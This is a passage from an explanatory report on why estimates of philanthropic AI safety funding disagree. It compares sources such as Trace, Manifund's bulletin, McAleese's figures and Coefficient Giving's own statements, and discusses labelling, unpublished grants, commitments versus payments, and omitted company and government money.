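The AI safety total also depends on how Trace labels each grant, because Trace imports every grant that Coefficient Giving and EA Funds (the LTFF's parent organisation) publish, including many for animal welfare and other causes. AI software assigns most of the cause labels, and Manifund cautions that they may be inaccurate. Coefficient Giving's grants range from $12,000 to $160 million, so one wrong label on a very large grant could change the total more than hundreds of wrong labels on small ones.

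For funders that don't report their giving, Trace includes lump estimates, each a single guessed amount in place of many grants. Its makers argue in *Announcing Trace* that "guesses are more helpful than nothing", and they label them as estimates. The $2.8 billion therefore includes both recorded grants and guesses.

The $2.8 billion launch total is also cumulative, so it cannot be compared with annual figures such as McAleese's $111.2 million for 2024 or the $566 million from the bulletin's rows for 2025. Averaged over the years since 2003, it comes to a little over $100 million a year, which is far too high for the early years and far too low for recent ones. The bulletin's figure for 2025 alone is about a fifth of the total.

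The growth of the database also doesn't measure how much funders gave between August and November, because some of the added grants may be older ones that had only just been found. By 1 November, Manifund put Trace's total at $3.5 billion across more than 4,900 grants, an increase of about $700 million and 400 grants since launch. The added grants averaged about $1.75 million each, compared with about $600,000 for those in the database at launch.

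### A fund that publishes few of its grants

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) shows how much a lump estimate can matter. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment company BlackRock, founded it in 2023 to pool money from several donors and respond quickly to urgent opportunities. AISTOF has raised more than $30 million and committed to more than 150 grants, but it publishes no yearly totals. The grants it makes through Manifund are public, and Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund* lists $4.6 million in grants to 46 projects since 2024.

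Trace puts AISTOF's total giving at $47 million and itemises 9% of it, or about $4.2 million. That is close to the amount on the Manifund page, so the itemised grants are probably mostly the same ones. The other $43 million or so is an estimate. The fund's own figure is "more than $30 million", so either that figure is out of date or Trace's estimate is too high.

Manifund's two products also give different 2026 figures for AISTOF. Both list $15 million for 2025, but for 2026 Trace lists $25 million and the bulletin lists $40 million. The higher figure comes from private communications, which readers cannot check. The July version used $10 million, a third of what the fund had raised in three years, so it reflected money raised rather than grants made.

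Timing could explain the difference. When Manifund published its list of sources, it had last updated Trace's lump estimates on 25 August. If the $25 million covers only money given by that date, the same pace would produce about $38 million by the end of December, close to the bulletin's forecast. But if it covers the full year, the two figures differ by $15 million, more than the 2026 forecast for BlueDot.

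### Other lists and directories

Besides the Donations List Website, *Announcing Trace* names four similar lists: grantmaking.ai, Longterm Wiki, OpenBook and the EA Grants Database. Trace's makers found none of them as comprehensive as they wanted. Readers can use these lists to look up grants, organisations or projects, but the lists don't give yearly totals. Grantmaking.ai, which operates under Manifund, aims to help donors find projects that still need money. In *Find funding fast*, its organisers describe their aim as "the most comprehensive public repository of donation opportunities" for existential AI safety. Grantmaking.ai has also run its own grant round, which gave $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants. Trace uses grantmaking.ai's data. AISafety.com keeps a directory for people seeking funding, which briefly describes each funder and shows whether it is accepting applications, but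 doesn't estimate how much the field receives.

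## Why estimates for the same funder and year disagree

In December 2024, a grant recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) wrote that more than half of philanthropic AI safety funding came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving (then Open Philanthropy) advises Good Ventures on its grants. The main estimates support the claim. Open Philanthropy accounts for 57% of McAleese's total for 2024, and Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the amounts in Manifund's table for 2025.

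An error about Coefficient Giving can outweigh errors about all the other funders. Manifund lists $409 million for it in 2025, out of $566 million across all rows. Coefficient Giving's own figure, for technical safety alone, is $157 million, and using it would reduce Manifund's total to $314 million.

### The figures for Coefficient Giving

Some of the competing figures come from Coefficient Giving itself. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, put its 2024 commitments to technical safety research at roughly $50 million in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025). A year later, its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gave $46 million for 2024 and $157 million for 2025. In September 2026, its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gave much higher figures, which also covered security and fieldbuilding, meaning spending on training, events and career support to bring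 people into AI safety work. Outsiders who worked from the public grants database arrived at other figures.

| Year | Amount | Who gave the figure, and when | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28 million | An outside analyst, autumn 2024 | Technical grants in the database |
| 2024 | $46 million | Coefficient Giving, March 2026 | Technical safety |
| 2024 | About $50 million | Berger, March 2025 | Technical safety research |
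| 2024 | $63.6 million | McAleese, January 2025 | AI safety grants in the database |
| 2024 | $168 million | Coefficient Giving, September 2026 | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| 2025 | $157 million | Coefficient Giving, March 2026 | Technical safety |
| 2025 | $324.3 million | Manifund, November 2026 | Public list of the Navigating Transformative AI Fund |
| 2025 | $351 million | Coefficient Giving, September 2026 | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
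| 2025 | $409.3 million | Manifund, November 2026 | The same public list plus that of the GCR Opportunities Fund |

The highest figure for 2024 is six times the lowest. Most of the difference between $46 million and $168 million comes from scope, since the funder published both figures more than a year after 2024 ended and had time to count all its grants. If "technical" means the same in both, about $122 million went to security and fieldbuilding. The small gap between $46 million and Berger's $50 million is harder to explain. Berger may have rounded, or the funder may have moved a few grants to another category or year.

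McAleese's estimate of $63.6 million isn't limited to technical work, so it should be broader than the technical figures, but it is far below $168 million. The early count probably missed grants that were not yet public. It may also have missed fieldbuilding grants, many of which Open Philanthropy filed under a separate programme for building capacity on global catastrophic risks. How much each contributed to the gap is unknown.

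The choice of figures also changes the growth rate. By the funder's own accounts, technical giving rose 3.4-fold from 2024 to 2025, while the wider group of technical safety, security and fieldbuilding only doubled. Comparing McAleese's figure for 2024 with Manifund's for 2025 gives growth of more than sixfold, but much of that comes from the change of source.

### A count made before the year was over

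The $28 million figure comes from an analyst who, about two months before the end of 2024, spent a few hours going through Open Philanthropy's database. The analyst separated policy grants from the rest, then sorted the rest by subject, such as interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), robustness or fieldbuilding. The analyst only occasionally looked beyond a grant's name to label it, and warned that there were definitely errors.

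The main finding was that 68% of technical safety funding in 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI models can do. The analyst calculated that without those grants, technical funding had fallen by about 80% since 2022.

An Open Philanthropy staff member replied that the $28 million count was incomplete because the year wasn't over and some approved grants had not yet appeared on the website. The staff member called it a modest underestimate and said it should not be compared with the figures for 2022 and 2023. It turned out to be about 60% of the final total.

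The missing grants seem to have changed the analyst's findings too. Berger later reported that the technical team had spent roughly $25 million on benchmarks for AI agents, about half of the year's $50 million. The analyst had attributed 68% of $28 million, or $19 million, to evaluations. That left $9 million for everything else, compared with about $25 million by Berger's figures. If the $9 million was an 80% fall, as the analyst found, other work received about $45 million in 2022, and Berger's figures would put the fall closer to 45%. The comparison is rough because Berger's "benchmarks" may be narrower than the analyst's "evaluations". But it suggests that the grants missing in the autumn were mostly for other kinds of work, and an estimator can't correct for that by scaling up the total.

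### Why the figures for 2025 differ

Coefficient Giving had most of a year to publish its 2025 grants, but by autumn 2026 its public lists still didn't match its own account. The Navigating Transformative AI Fund's list has 189 grants worth $324.3 million, less than the $351 million that Coefficient Giving says it committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding alone. Manifund takes this gap as a sign that the public database understates the funder's AI giving.

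Unpublished grants are one likely cause. Another is that some fieldbuilding grants are probably on the second list, which covers the Global Catastrophic Risks (GCR) Opportunities Fund. Adding that list's $85.0 million gives Manifund's $409.3 million, but may also include grants for work on other catastrophes. The higher figure could therefore include grants outside AI safety and still omit some within it. Manifund does not know how much the unpublished grants are worth.

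Money from other donors may also explain some of the difference. According to Berger, the database generally leaves out grants that Coefficient Giving recommends to donors other than Good Ventures. Berger put these grants at about 15% of the funds Coefficient Giving raised or directed in 2024. In 2025 they came to more than $200 million out of just over $1 billion, across all causes. Coefficient Giving hasn't broken down the $351 million by donor, so outsiders can't tell how much of it will ever appear in the database.

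Totals for past years can also change. In the two weeks to 1 October 2026, the GCR Opportunities Fund's total for 2025 fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million, apparently because Coefficient Giving had changed the date or category of some grants. Two people using the same method two weeks apart would therefore have got different totals.

Some grants never appear in a funder's public database. The LTFF's database lists 700 grants worth $30.6 million over the fund's lifetime, but a payout chart from EA Funds shows 823 grants worth $35.5 million. The two sources match to the dollar for 2025, so the missing grants are from other years. Waiting longer before counting therefore does not always give a more complete total.

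### What the $1 billion for 2026 covers

Manifund describes Coefficient Giving's $1 billion for 2026 as an allocation to catastrophic risks, citing a post by Luke Muehlhauser, a senior member of the funder's staff. That would include biosecurity and leave less than the full amount for AI safety. But in September Coefficient Giving said it was on track to commit over $1 billion to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. It counted biosecurity separately, at more than $150 million so far that year.

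If the September statement is right, catastrophic risks as a whole will receive at least $1.15 billion, and the figure in Manifund's row is too low. If $1 billion has to cover biosecurity too, AI safety will get less than $850 million. The September statement is the better guide to AI safety funding because it names the areas it covers, but it is a forecast. Six months earlier, Coefficient Giving had warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026.

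The forecast is plausible given the funder's overall budget. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reported that Coefficient Giving was on track to give away $2 billion across all causes in 2026. Under the forecast, AI safety would receive about half of that, up from about a third in 2025. In the same interview, Berger said the organisation had already spent more than twice as much as last year. If Berger meant all of 2025, spending would already be above $2 billion with four months of 2026 left, so Berger may have been comparing the same months of each year.

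Very little of the $1 billion was visible in public by November. Coefficient Giving says it committed $352 million in August alone, while its two public lists together showed $286.9 million for the whole year so far. Manifund found three large grants missing from the database:

- $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation
- more than $70 million for Redwood Research
- $10 million for an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety

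They add up to at least $240 million, about as much as all 75 grants on the Navigating Transformative AI Fund's list for 2026.

Part of the $1 billion will also reach recipients after 2026. The Redwood money covers two years, and a $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, covers three. Together they total $138 million, or about $58 million a year if each is spread evenly over its term.

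Estimates may also differ in how they classify investments. When Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures invest in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, they now donate the shares by default to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that they have no financial interest in companies their policy work might affect. The charity says Coefficient Giving plans to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in such companies by the end of 2027. The same money can pay for AI safety work and leave a malaria charity with a valuable asset. An estimator could reasonably count it under either cause, but including it under both would count it twice.

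### A decline that depended on missing grants

In November 2025, another writer tried to update the record of effective altruism funding, having found no summary newer than 2022. The writer added up grants across all causes, adjusted them for inflation and removed overlaps between funders. For 2025, the writer judged how far into the year each funder's data was complete and scaled it up to a full year. Data from GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, seemed complete through June, so the writer dropped its later grants and doubled the first-half total.

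The resulting estimates showed a steady decline since 2022, the year FTX collapsed. Readers soon found money that the method had missed. GiveWell expected to grant $350 million that year, $155 million more than the writer's figure. Another reader pointed to evidence that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks.

The writer added more funders and raised Open Philanthropy's figures for 2024 and 2025 to allow for unpublished grants. After these changes, the evidence no longer showed an overall decline, and the writer stopped endorsing some of the original observations. The writer acknowledged that the recent years now included unpublished grants but the earlier years did not. A chart of these figures would tend to overstate growth.

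Doubling half a year's grants to estimate the full year, as Manifund did in its first forecast for Longview, can be inaccurate because giving can be uneven. Coefficient Giving, for example, gave $352 million in one month of 2026.

### Labels and missing rounds in SFF's totals

SFF publishes its recommendations in detail, so lag and secrecy affect estimates of its funding less, and the effect of labelling is easier to see. One analyst read the websites of the 89 organisations that SFF recommended for funding in 2025 and assigned each to one or two causes. The grants came to about $34.2 million. Counting only organisations that clearly worked mainly on AI gave $28.2 million, and adding the full grants of those that did some AI work gave $30.6 million. The analyst took the midpoint, $29.4 million, or 86% of the total. Biosecurity received about $2.6 million, and most of the rest went to a range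 of causes, including fertility, longevity and forecasting.

Manifund lists $35 million for SFF in 2025, which is SFF's published total, so how grants are labelled changes the figure by $4 million to $7 million. Labelling also affects the figure for Longview Philanthropy, which said it directed over $75 million in 2025. Manifund lists $60 million because the $75 million covers all of Longview's giving.

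Estimates of SFF's 2024 funding differ by more than labels can explain. McAleese's figure is $13.2 million. The recommender who wrote about Good Ventures said the latest round alone had allocated more than $19 million, and a chart on SFF's homepage shows $41 million for the year. If 86% of that went to AI, as in 2025, the AI share would be about $35 million, more than 2.5 times McAleese's figure. McAleese may have counted only part of the year's giving or used a list that SFF later extended, but the cause is unknown.

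McAleese's figures show SFF's funding falling by more than half between 2023 and 2024, while SFF's own chart shows it rising from $33 million to $41 million. Using $35 million for SFF would raise McAleese's 2024 total for the whole field by about a fifth.

### Money approved and money paid

The OpenAI Foundation, for example, has committed far more than it has paid out. In March 2026 it pledged to grant $1 billion within a year (Beaty 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*). By late September it had announced commitments of $815 million and approved grant agreements worth over $750 million, but had paid out just under $200 million, according to an Inside Philanthropy report cited by Manifund. The $1 billion goal counts approved agreements, so the foundation could meet it while still holding most of the money.

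In December, *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported that over the previous eight months the OpenAI Foundation had approved $1 billion and paid out several hundred million dollars. An estimate of the foundation's giving in 2026 could fairly use either number, as long as it specified approvals or payments.

These figures cover all the foundation's programmes, so none of them is for AI safety alone. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million in grants for life-science datasets. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) reports that another $50 million went to 163 community nonprofits. The foundation has not published a list of its AI resilience grants, so nobody outside it can separate the AI safety part.

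The same difference in scope explains why two 2025 figures for the OpenAI Foundation disagree. Manifund lists $0, but Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on a tax filing that shows about $41 million in grants to over 200 organisations. Much of that money probably came from an earlier $50 million fund for community nonprofits, which few estimators would count as AI safety funding.

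Some commitments are never paid. The Navigation Fund, cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund thinks the funding never materialised, and the figure is no longer on the fund's website. SFF withdrew one recommendation three days after announcing its 2026 results, although it had already paid the same person an earlier, faster grant.

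### Companies, donated computing and governments

Neither McAleese's table for 2024 nor Manifund's bulletin includes what AI companies pay their own safety researchers, and McAleese's separate estimate for company teams dates from 2023. Companies may now spend more on safety than many of the foundations in Manifund's table.

Company spending is also hard to classify. OpenAI committed $1 billion in AI tools, training and technical aid to help operators of essential services in the United States defend against cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). An estimator who counts only research on making advanced AI safe would leave this out, while one who includes all efforts to limit harm from AI could add as much as Coefficient Giving's entire row for 2026.

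Trackers have to put a price on donated computing before they can add it to cash. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA committed computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Spread evenly, that is $50 million a year, more than Manifund expects from Lightcone Commons in 2026. But the market price of computing can be well above what it costs NVIDIA to supply, and researchers might not have bought that much computing if they had been given cash. Manifund mentions the pledge below its table but leaves it out of the rows. It does the same with a $5 million commitment from Mercor, a company that sells AI training data and will provide part of the commitment as experts' time.

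Manifund's table also omits government money. AI Forge, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation, offers university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work on subjects such as interpretability and control. The British government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, but nobody has published how much each gave. Schmidt Sciences and the Tactical Opportunities Fund already have rows in Manifund's table, so adding the whole £27 million would count some money twice, and leaving it out would miss whatever the companies gave.
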